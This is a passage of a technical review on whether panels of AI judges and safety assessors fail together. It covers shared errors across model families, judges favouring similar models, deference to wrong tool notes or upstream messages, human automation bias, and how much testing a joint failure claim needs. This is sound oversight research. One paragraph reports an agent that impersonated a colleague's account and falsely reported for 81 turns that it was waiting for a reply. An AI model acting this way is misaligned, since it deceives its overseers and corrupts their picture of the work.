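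Models can easily agree more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options seem plausible to everyone. But some pairs of models matched much more often than others. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a company was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with about 8. Accurate models also agreed on more of their errors than inaccurate ones did. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for a shared company.

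Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 picked the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A team that chose assessors from different companies could have counted these two as independent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with accuracy in 130 models from 2024 or earlier. They compared each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers, using the measure

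κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

κ is zero when two models agree only as often as two independent models with the same accuracies would be expected to. κ rose steadily from the weakest group of models to the strongest. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty explains little of the trend.

Better models can fail together less often even when their errors are more correlated, because each model is wrong less often. Suppose two older models are each wrong on 30% of items with an error correlation of 0.3, and two newer ones are each wrong on 5% with a correlation of 0.6. Both older models are wrong on 15.3% of items, and both newer models on 3.1%. But the assumption that errors are independent becomes less accurate as models improve. Multiplying the individual error rates would understate the older pair's joint rate by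 a factor of 1.7 and the newer pair's by a factor of 12.

### Judges that share the author's mistakes

Similar errors also affect how one model judges another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B had scored only 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

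All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. After the researchers controlled for each model's true accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the mark it received was still between 0.35 and 0.65. Nobody has yet directly tested whether similarity causes the higher marks by making a model less similar to a judge while keeping its ability the same.

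Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks for correct answers wherever the key was wrong.

These results suggest that a model would often approve a mistake it would have made itself. The experiments with coding agents had left that question open. An AI reviewer may therefore overrate an AI-written hazard analysis even if the two models come from different companies.

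### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli measured how much the mistakes of nine AI judges overlapped. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

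The nine judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which makes the judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from two different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Five judges provided 90% of the independence that all nine did.

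The result barely changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or allowed more randomness in the answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Giving more accurate judges more weight in the vote raised accuracy only to 72.2%.

People appeared to be more independent than the models. Kohli estimated that human panels provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three language tests, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. However, he simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human answers, so the estimate does not account for the habits of individual people. The comparison also favours people because the right answer was defined as whatever most people said. A misreading shared by nine in ten people would therefore count as correct, and anyone who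 read the sentence properly would be marked wrong.

The same problem affects the models' scores, because people disagree about many of these sentence pairs. An "error" shared by nine models may be a defensible reading that most people did not choose. On the items that all nine missed, more than half of the confusions came from models answering "contradiction" too readily, which could reflect a stricter view of when two sentences are compatible.

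Two checks suggest that disputed labels are not the main cause. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the right answer is fixed in advance, the panel had 1.99 effective votes. The second check matters more for safety work because the judges were highly accurate (92.7%), but their remaining errors were still strongly correlated.

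### When every model is wrong

In June 2026, Chen tested a much larger and newer pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition problems from the MATH-500 set, an all-wrong rate of 5.2%. The 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, because the estimate is based on only 17 such problems.

A Gaussian copula fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%, so the actual rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Fitting a separate correlation to every pair of models raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The prediction matched the actual rate for two models, as it has to, but fell further below it as Chen added more.

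Chen's first calculation, which gave a ratio of 32, used the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong scores. A Gaussian copula needs the correlation between the continuous quantities assumed to underlie those scores. A team that makes this mistake would greatly exaggerate how surprising its models' joint failures are.

Because no vote or router (a program that sends each question to one model) can be right when every model is wrong, the 17 missed problems limit the gain from combining models. The best single model solved 83.6% of the problems and a perfect router would have solved 94.8%. The most that combining could add is therefore

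best model's error rate − all-wrong rate = 16.4% − 5.2% = 11.2 percentage points.

Actual routers gain much less than perfect routing would. On an easier mix of questions where perfect routing would have added 4.4 points, a trained router scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. Another router, GPT-5-mini, read each question and a summary of every model's strengths, and chose the same model every time.

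A safety panel can reach this limit on hazardous items by using the any-flag rule, which flags an item if any member flags it. This rule doesn't require working out which member is right, but it also causes more false alarms.

The question format can hide joint failure. Chen tested models on 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and at least one model answered each question correctly. He then gave the models 79 GPQA questions without the answer options, and every model was wrong on 10 of them (12.7%, with an interval from 6.2% to 22.0%). With the options included, the rate for the same 79 questions was about zero.

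Lucky guesses explain much of this difference. If 50 models guess at random among four options, the chance that all of them miss is less than one in a million, even if none of them understands the question. (Five AI judges graded the answers written without options, so a shared grading error could account for some of the ten.)

A hazard review is probably more like the version without options, even though it may have only two possible verdicts, "safe" and "unsafe". An assessor that misses a hazard has no reason to guess between them, so it will usually return "safe", as will every other assessor that missed the same hazard.

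### Voting against the best member

Majority voting helps only when enough models are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority vote scored only 84.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5% alone, and three other models also beat the vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

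In the newest large panel study, *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical exam questions in September 2026. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus. The vote of all twelve scored 88.0%. Qwen 3.7 Plus alone scored 88.3%, a difference well within chance, at about a tenth of the cost.

This table compares the three panels, with scores in per cent. The averages for single members follow from the published scores:

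| Test | Models | Average member | Majority vote | Best member | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 9 | 67.5 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.9 |
| Colombian law | 15 | 74.6 | 84.3 | 90.5 | 98.4 |
| Medical exams | 12 | 81.6 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 96.5 |

On Kohli's other three tests, the best judge beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 points.

One fair objection is that the best member is known only afterwards. Every vote in the table beat the average member by 4 to 10 points. A team that would otherwise pick a model at random should prefer the panel, which outscored 11 of the 15 models on law and 11 of the 12 on medicine. Kohli acknowledges that finding the best judge takes labelled items, and the best judge can change with the task. His best judge was Qwen3-32B on one set of sentence pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another set with the same three labels.

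The objection is weaker when a team wants safety credit. A safety case needs a measured failure rate, and the team can use the same labelled items to measure the panel's rate and each member's. These items only need to identify a good model, not the best one. In the law test, 305 questions were enough to separate Gemini 3.1 Pro from all the others. They could not separate the next three models, but those were within 1.3 points of each other, so choosing the wrong one would have made little difference. The team should measure the chosen model again on fresh items, because the winner of any comparison was probably a little lucky. Without labelled items, a panel still protects against a bad choice of model, but the team can't claim a failure rate for the panel.

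A carefully chosen panel can beat its best member, though usually not by much. Nananukul and Kejriwal tried every possible panel of their twelve models. The best one, with four members, scored 89.4%, 1.1 points more than the best single model. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test with 359 multiple-choice questions, the best five-model vote scored 92.5%, compared with 90.0% for the best single model. Both studies chose the panel using the same questions they scored it on, so these gains are upper limits.

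Chen formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models. On hard questions, the majority vote scored 10 points lower on average than the panel's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. But among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three runs of the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also found a modest benefit when they held accuracy equal. From 38 models, they selected five-model panels whose members' replies to unrelated prompts differed most in structure. These panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels with equally accurate members.

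Nobody seems to have published a comparable panel result for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The models on a panel can't all be wrong more often than the most accurate one is, so these models should all fail together less often on questions like the ones above. It is unknown how many of their remaining errors they share.

### Model failure or faulty question?

A question that every model misses may be flawed. In the Colombian law test, all 15 models missed the same five questions, and Manrique and colleagues looked for the reasons. One question depended on a government resolution that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. Only the other two look like clear model failures. Their correct answers were "both" and "none", but the models chose a more specific option. Another question, which 14 of the 15 models missed, contained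 the self-contradictory option "thirty percent (10%)".

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which all twelve models, including three leading models that scored above 67% overall, scored zero on one group of questions in Bengali. A defect in the questions caused the zero scores, and a check that the numbers matched across translations had not detected it.

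Grading can also be wrong. Chen's first grading program misread long answers and got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points, so he had to regrade everything. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in 24 models' errors that overall skill did not explain. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came mostly from one very small model.

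Researchers use agreement among models to find faulty questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal flagged every question that all twelve models missed and on which at least eight chose the same answer. *The Shared Word* (2026), which tests models on Dutch word puzzles, had too many wrong answers to check them all by hand, so it checked only those that occurred at least six times, in case they were valid alternatives. Removing suspect questions doesn't always change scores much. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, leaving out more than a third of the Amharic questions changed the accuracy of the top five models by at most 1.3 points.

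These checks find only questions on which the models disagree with the answer key, so they cannot find a wrong answer in the key that the models also give. That error is more dangerous for a safety panel because the models share it with the experts who wrote the key.

A faulty question can also matter for safety. The missing resolution made the law question an unfair test of legal knowledge. But if a hazard file lacked a document in the same way, the assessors' shared error would be a real common cause failure.

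*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a method that finds shared errors without an answer key. Each model judges two opposite claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because both have accepted the false one. Suppose two models share an error on 10 of 100 pairs of claims, and on 6 of those 10 they each accept both claims. The method detects those 6 errors but misses the other 4, where both models accepted only the false claim.

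The guarantee fails if both claims in a pair could be true or both false. It also covers only contradictions, so a low count of them does not show that two models share few errors. An assessor trained to be consistent would rarely contradict itself, so the method would miss nearly all of its errors.

### What unanimous agreement is worth

Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges had made errors independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The panel did no better than any single judge on these pairs, because all nine gave the same answer. Agreement did identify the easier pairs, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the 681 pairs where at least one judge disagreed.

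Other tests of agreement found similar or higher error rates. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions (5.7%) about writing systems. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. Contradictions alone were enough to prove that 2% to 11% were false. On simple factual statements the share was below 3%, so the value of agreement depends heavily on the kind of claim.

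In a small exploratory check, Ding found that GPT models and two Claude models confidently gave the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. An answer can therefore be wrong even when a second company's model gives it with equal confidence.

Agreement can still help a team decide which items people should check. Kohli's counts imply that reviewing only the 681 disputed items would have exposed 251 of the panel's 280 errors. But reviewers would have had to read two thirds of the items, and they would have missed the other 29 errors, on which all nine judges agreed.

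## What makes two assessors fail on different cases?

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, yet all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Choosing models from different companies removes only part of what they have in common. Assessors can fail on the same cases because they share a base model or training data, or because they were trained on another model's outputs. They can also fail together because a task gives them the same instructions, source documents, or tools, or because the same earlier stage of processing feeds them all.

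### Causes inside the models

Many AI products are adaptations of one base model, a large network that a developer trains first and then adjusts for particular uses. A blind spot in the base model can survive in every product built on it. The obvious remedy is to add a second assessor with a different base model. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' missions, using different base models weakened the link between two agents' failures.

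Choosing models from different families may reduce the correlation between their errors much more than it reduces their joint failure rate. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

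The joint rate depends on accuracy as well as correlation:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + φ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two assessors each accept 25% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept the same false claim 13.0% of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate assessor whose correlation with the other is 0.26 lowers this joint rate to 11.1%. But if the replacement accepts 30% of false claims, the joint rate is 12.7%, barely lower than before. Across the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the joint rate ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models a team picks matters far more than whether they come from different families.

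Some recent models seem to make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as they checked agents' work against grading criteria. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This may be partly because some models were stricter than others. False alarms occur on sound items and misses on faulty ones, so a strict assessor's false alarms cannot coincide with a lenient assessor's misses. A safety team would need to know how much the misses alone overlap.

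Models from different families may have learned from much of the same text. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes correlated errors among agents partly to shared training data and partly to similar preferences instilled in later training. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests training models on different subsets of the data. Few users of large language models could do that, and most cannot find out what the training data contained. Separate documents can also repeat the same false belief if it is common among engineers. No published experiment seems to have trained otherwise identical language models on separate data and counted the hazards they both missed.

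Developers also train models on the answers of other models, usually stronger ones. The student can pick up its teacher's mistakes along with its skills, even if their designs and developers differ. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends AI judges with clearly different training lineages, which a buyer can only establish by asking the developers. Buyers have good reason to ask, because some pairs of models make nearly identical errors, as the Google and Writer models did in Kim and colleagues' study. How much choosing different lineages reduces joint failure is unknown.

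### Instructions, documents and tools

Different models can miss the same problem because nobody asked them to look for it. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,600 unanswerable questions about images. The relevant text was illegible, for example, or the question contradicted the picture. Without an instruction to check for such problems, the best model detected half of them and GPT-5 detected 15%. When told to check first, GPT-5 detected 84%, but several models also rejected more of the valid questions.

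The gain came from correcting the instruction for every model, which is different from giving each model its own wording. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, varying the prompt style barely reduced the overlap in failures. Ron and colleagues found that rewording the request around an ambiguous specification does not help either. A second author could write instructions directly from the plant's safety requirements without seeing the first set, but that remains untested.

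A shared source document can lead assessors to the same error, even if some of them would have answered correctly without it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites an experiment called ClashEval, in which models replaced their own correct answer with a wrong retrieved one in more than 60% of cases, though less often when the error was implausible. The remedy is to add a second document that has a separate origin and was not copied from the first. For example, assessors could check a manufacturer's data sheet against a regulator's test record. Splitting a single file between assessors is no substitute, and in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debate experiment it reduced accuracy to below chance.

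In their own experiment, Liu and Gao asked AI models to find vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions, and supplied notes from a tool that analyses code by fixed rules. Some notes were fabricated, either as false assurances that a missing safety check was present or as false alarms that an existing check was missing. The share of real vulnerabilities that models caught was up to 19 percentage points lower with a false assurance than with a true note on the same code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it.

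The researchers tested eleven model configurations from four vendors, one at a time. The models differed in how far they deferred, but on average false assurances swayed their verdicts more than false alarms did. If a panel relies on one faulty analyser, its members' verdicts would therefore tend to shift together towards "safe".

Liu and Gao also tried to reduce this deference. The best prompt instruction worked at first but failed on new data. Adding a separate step, in which the model checked each note against the code before the audit, worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions, it raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been chance.

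### An error in an earlier stage

Suppose a scanned drawing gives a vessel's pressure rating as 1.5 bar, and its relief valve opens at 10 bar. The program that converts the scan to text misses the blurred decimal point and produces "15 bar". Three AI models compare 10 with 15, and all three answer "safe". They reason correctly from the wrong rating, so they miss that the vessel could burst before the valve opens. A fourth model reading the same text would also compare 10 with 15, so its agreement would not be evidence that the vessel is safe.

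Zhou and colleagues tested two systems in which a model received only a transcript of the image. Such a model cannot detect that a figure was blurred or partly covered, because the transcript does not record it.

Let q be the share of dangerous designs that the text converter misreads in a way that hides the danger, and a the share of the others that each assessor misses. If the assessors are otherwise independent and one alarm is enough, m assessors behind one converter all miss

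q + (1 − q)aᵐ.

If each assessor has its own converter, and the converters err independently, the rate is

[q + (1 − q)a]ᵐ.

With q at 2% and a at 10%, the results are:

| Arrangement | Dangerous designs missed |
|---|---|
| One converter, one assessor | 11.8% |
| One converter, two assessors | 3.0% |
| One converter, three assessors | 2.1% |
| One converter, any number of assessors | At least 2% |
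| Two converters, each with its own assessor | 1.4% |
| Three converters, each with its own assessor | 0.2% |

Two complete chains, each with its own converter, do better than any number of assessors behind one converter. But if the scan is blurred, both converters may misread it, and somebody has to check the original drawing or the vessel.

Assessors that see an earlier model's conclusion can adopt its errors even when they also have the original evidence. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five developers on questions with the evidence provided, with and without a message from an upstream model. In 2,667 cases, the receiving model answered correctly without the message. Adding the message made 297 of those answers (11.1%) wrong, and the rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and test. The researchers examined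 82 of these reversals and found that the receiving model had adopted the message's answer in 77.

Telling the receivers to put the evidence first did not reduce these reversals. Letting them answer before they saw the message did not help either, because they then revised their correct answers. Removing the message helped when it was wrong but lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points when it was right. As with copies that debate, recording each assessor's first verdict preserves any alarm that the assessor later withdraws.

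Late checks may also come long after the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using an AI model to annotate them. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction.

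Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Ten assessors reading those reports might all have found nothing wrong, but checking the list of users would have revealed the problem. Wang and colleagues judge that independent reviewers of the unused evidence, and fresh checks against the outside system, could have detected most of the failures they studied. They inferred this from the records and did not rerun the tasks with such checks.

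### Checks that do not use an AI model

In the vessel example, a separate calculation can catch errors in a model's arithmetic, but if it starts from the misread 15 bar, it will approve the valve too. A rule-based check could expose the misreading by testing whether the vessel's rating fits its wall thickness, but only if someone had written that rule beforehand and the thickness was legible on the drawing.

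A formal proof checker confirms that every step of a proof follows from stated assumptions. The proof can cover every possible input, which testing rarely can, but the checker cannot establish whether the assumptions describe the real plant. A valid proof that Ariane 4's velocity value would always fit into an integer would not have prevented the failure of Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory.

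A physical measurement can bypass the documents. An inspector who reads the rating plate on the vessel, or a technician who runs a controlled pressure test, does not depend on the scan. But the measurement covers only one vessel at one time and relies on a calibrated instrument. It also can't help someone review a design that nobody has built yet.

A different method adds little if it checks what the AI already gets right. In a preliminary study, Liu and Gao extracted 337 claims about program structure from a model's reasoning, and all were correct, so a structural checker would have had nothing to fix. The model's errors in finding vulnerabilities were mostly omissions and poor judgements, which may be why even accurate notes from the analyser raised accuracy by only about 2 points.

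Gorbett and colleagues' contradiction check can catch some errors that models share by flagging pairs of models that both accept a claim and its opposite. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their text answers, depending on the dataset. It missed the rest because they involved no contradiction.

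Rule-based checks should report separately from the AI assessors. If a model reads the rule-based result before it gives a verdict, a false "no problem found" can lead both to miss the problem, as it did in Liu and Gao's experiment.

### Radar, lidar and cameras with separate training data

Automated driving has one of the most developed proposals for separating AI channels. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) covers the framework behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. In the paper's simplified example, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a camera each feed a separate neural network. Engineers train the three networks on independent datasets, and the car brakes if at least two channels request it.

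The example shows how much the assumption of independence is worth. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. So as not to treat the first sensor as perfect, Werling and colleagues add one to each number of misses and two to the number of trials. This gives miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors fail together with probability

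p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1 in 90,000. Testing the complete system without the assumption would take about 100,000 encounters with no failure, a hundred times as many.

A rare shared weakness would invalidate this result. If one encounter in 10,000 causes both radar and lidar to fail, the vote fails at least nine times as often as predicted, and the 1,000 trials have a 90% chance of including no such encounter.

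Werling and colleagues describe a plausible shared weakness in radar and lidar software. Both can have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from its background, although the sensors work on different principles and the networks learned from different data. All three channels share the same road scene and the same tools for training and evaluating the networks, so engineers have to analyse those tools for errors. Rain can shorten the detection distance and lengthen the braking distance at the same time. The full framework therefore estimates each sensor's performance separately for each dangerous scenario and models the causes that affect several parts of the system. Separate datasets are one of several measures, and the example does not isolate their effect.

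Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested two other ways to separate assessors in a driving simulator. They fed images from up to five cameras to one detection model, and then one camera's image to up to five models. With a single camera and model, 19.4% of detections were wrong. The share that every version got wrong, which no vote can correct, fell to 9.7% with five cameras and 4.4% with five models.

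The cameras were at most 1.2 metres apart, so their views were similar, and the researchers scored all of them on what the central camera could see. The comparison therefore does not prove that different models are generally better than different inputs. The votes also did not recover everything they could have. On a standard accuracy score, one model with one camera scored 0.522. The best vote with four models scored 0.609, but every voting rule with five cameras scored below 0.39.

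### A person as the second assessor

People seem to be the available assessors that differ most from AI models. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* argues that people miss hazards because they are tired, absorbed in another task or accustomed to bad practice, and that AI models have none of these weaknesses. It calculates that if a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, only 6% would get past both. With a tired person who spots 50%, that rises to 15%.

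Both figures come from multiplying the individual miss rates, which assumes independence. A person and a model may have learned from the same textbooks and may be reading the same incomplete hazard record. The article also acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI.

Such deference is called automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a strict way to measure it by counting how often a wrong output overrides a person's initially correct judgement. Gong and colleagues measured nearly the same thing in AI models.

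Wrong suggestions from an AI can strongly affect radiologists' judgments. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing an AI's suggestions. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

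These rates imply that an inexperienced reader and the AI were both wrong in about 24% of cases. If they had erred independently at the same individual rates, the figure would have been about 11%. For very experienced readers, it was 16%, compared with 9% if errors had been independent. The experiment had an unusually high share of wrong suggestions, and its design does not show how much of the excess came from readers deferring to the AI and how much from cases that were hard for everyone. Other research on computer-aided detection gives more direct evidence of deference, since wrong prompts made readers miss cancers that they had identified correctly without help.

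The effect is sometimes smaller. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people from the US Military Academy and the general public on an identification task, and found automation bias rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Effort also matters. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work.

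One remedy is to have the person reach a verdict before seeing the AI's, which reduced over-reliance on the AI in research cited by Liu and Gao. This works best if the first verdict stays on record, because a reviewer who can quietly revise it may still withdraw a correct alarm.

### What the MASAI trial shows

Breast screening provides a rare large-scale test of people and AI working together. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer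 screening*.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
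|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Sensitivity, a secondary outcome, was higher with AI, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

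This is strong evidence that the AI-supported workflow can replace standard double reading in a programme like Sweden's. It is much weaker evidence on whether radiologists and AI fail independently. The AI determined how many people read each examination, and its marks could influence what they saw. The trial did not record separate verdicts from a radiologist and the AI on every examination, so nobody can calculate from its results how often both would have missed the same cancer. The extra cancers detected suggest that the AI contributed something a second radiologist often did not. They could have been found because of the marks, closer attention to high-risk examinations, or both.

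The trial measured the outcome of the whole process, so it justified the new workflow without relying on independence between the assessors. That outcome could change if a different AI were used or if radiologists deferred to the AI more, even if the AI were equally accurate.

### Shared causes and defences

| Shared cause | What could separate the assessors | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
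| Base model | Models from different families, tested as a pair | Mixed: correlation falls, but Gorbett and colleagues found little change in joint errors |
| Training data | Separate datasets | Weak: proposed for driving, with no test of its effect alone |
| Another model's outputs | Different training lineages | None: a recommendation only |
| Instructions | A second set, written from the safety requirements | Weak: rewording does little, and separate authorship is untested |
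| Source documents | A second source with a separate origin | Weak: wrong documents clearly mislead models, but the remedy is untested |
| Tools | A separate check of each tool result | Moderate: a clear gain for one of Liu and Gao's two models |
| Earlier processing stage | A second complete chain, or a return to the original | Strong in principle, with little direct testing |
| Physical sensing | Sensors that work on different principles | Moderate: sound engineering, but some scenes defeat several sensors |
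| A person's view of the AI verdict | A human verdict recorded first | Moderate: deciding first reduces over-reliance |

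## How much testing supports a claim about joint failure?

A team can test a panel of AI assessors as a whole, as the MASAI trial did with a screening process. The team gives every assessor the same items, for which experts know the right answers, and counts the items on which the panel fails. It needs enough items to show that these joint failures are rare.

### The rule of three

If a panel fails jointly on a share p of demands, the probability of seeing no joint failures in n independent demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this drops below 5% at n = 2,995. A team that sees no joint failures in 2,995 representative demands can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

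After n demands without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests for harmful AI outputs. If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, the result shows only that the harm rate is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence.

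Any joint failure during the test raises the number of demands needed, which is approximately:

| Joint failures seen | To claim below 1 in 100 | To claim below 1 in 1,000 | To claim below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

For a claim about missed hazards, only dangerous items count as demands. If one design in ten is dangerous, a team would need about 30,000 designs to get 3,000 that could reveal a miss.

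A panel that meets the claim can still fail the test. If its true joint failure rate is 1 in 2,000, it has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 demands without a joint failure. The confidence interval in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) implies that supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 7,700 random cases when the true rate is 1 in 2,000.

Supporting a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 demands without a failure, whether the verdicts come from one assessor or five. If a team could assume that two assessors fail independently, about 95 items with no misses by either would be enough, because each miss rate would be below about 3.2% and the joint rate, their product, below 0.1%. That assumption would replace about 97% of the testing, so a safety case should not accept it without evidence.

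### Where testing runs out

Testing cannot practically establish much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it first failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

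Butler and Finelli also showed how a long test can mislead a team about independence. If program versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. The team might conclude that the versions fail independently. It would then calculate a failure rate for a majority vote of three that is more than 300 times too low. They concluded that without independence, engineers have to measure joint failures directly.

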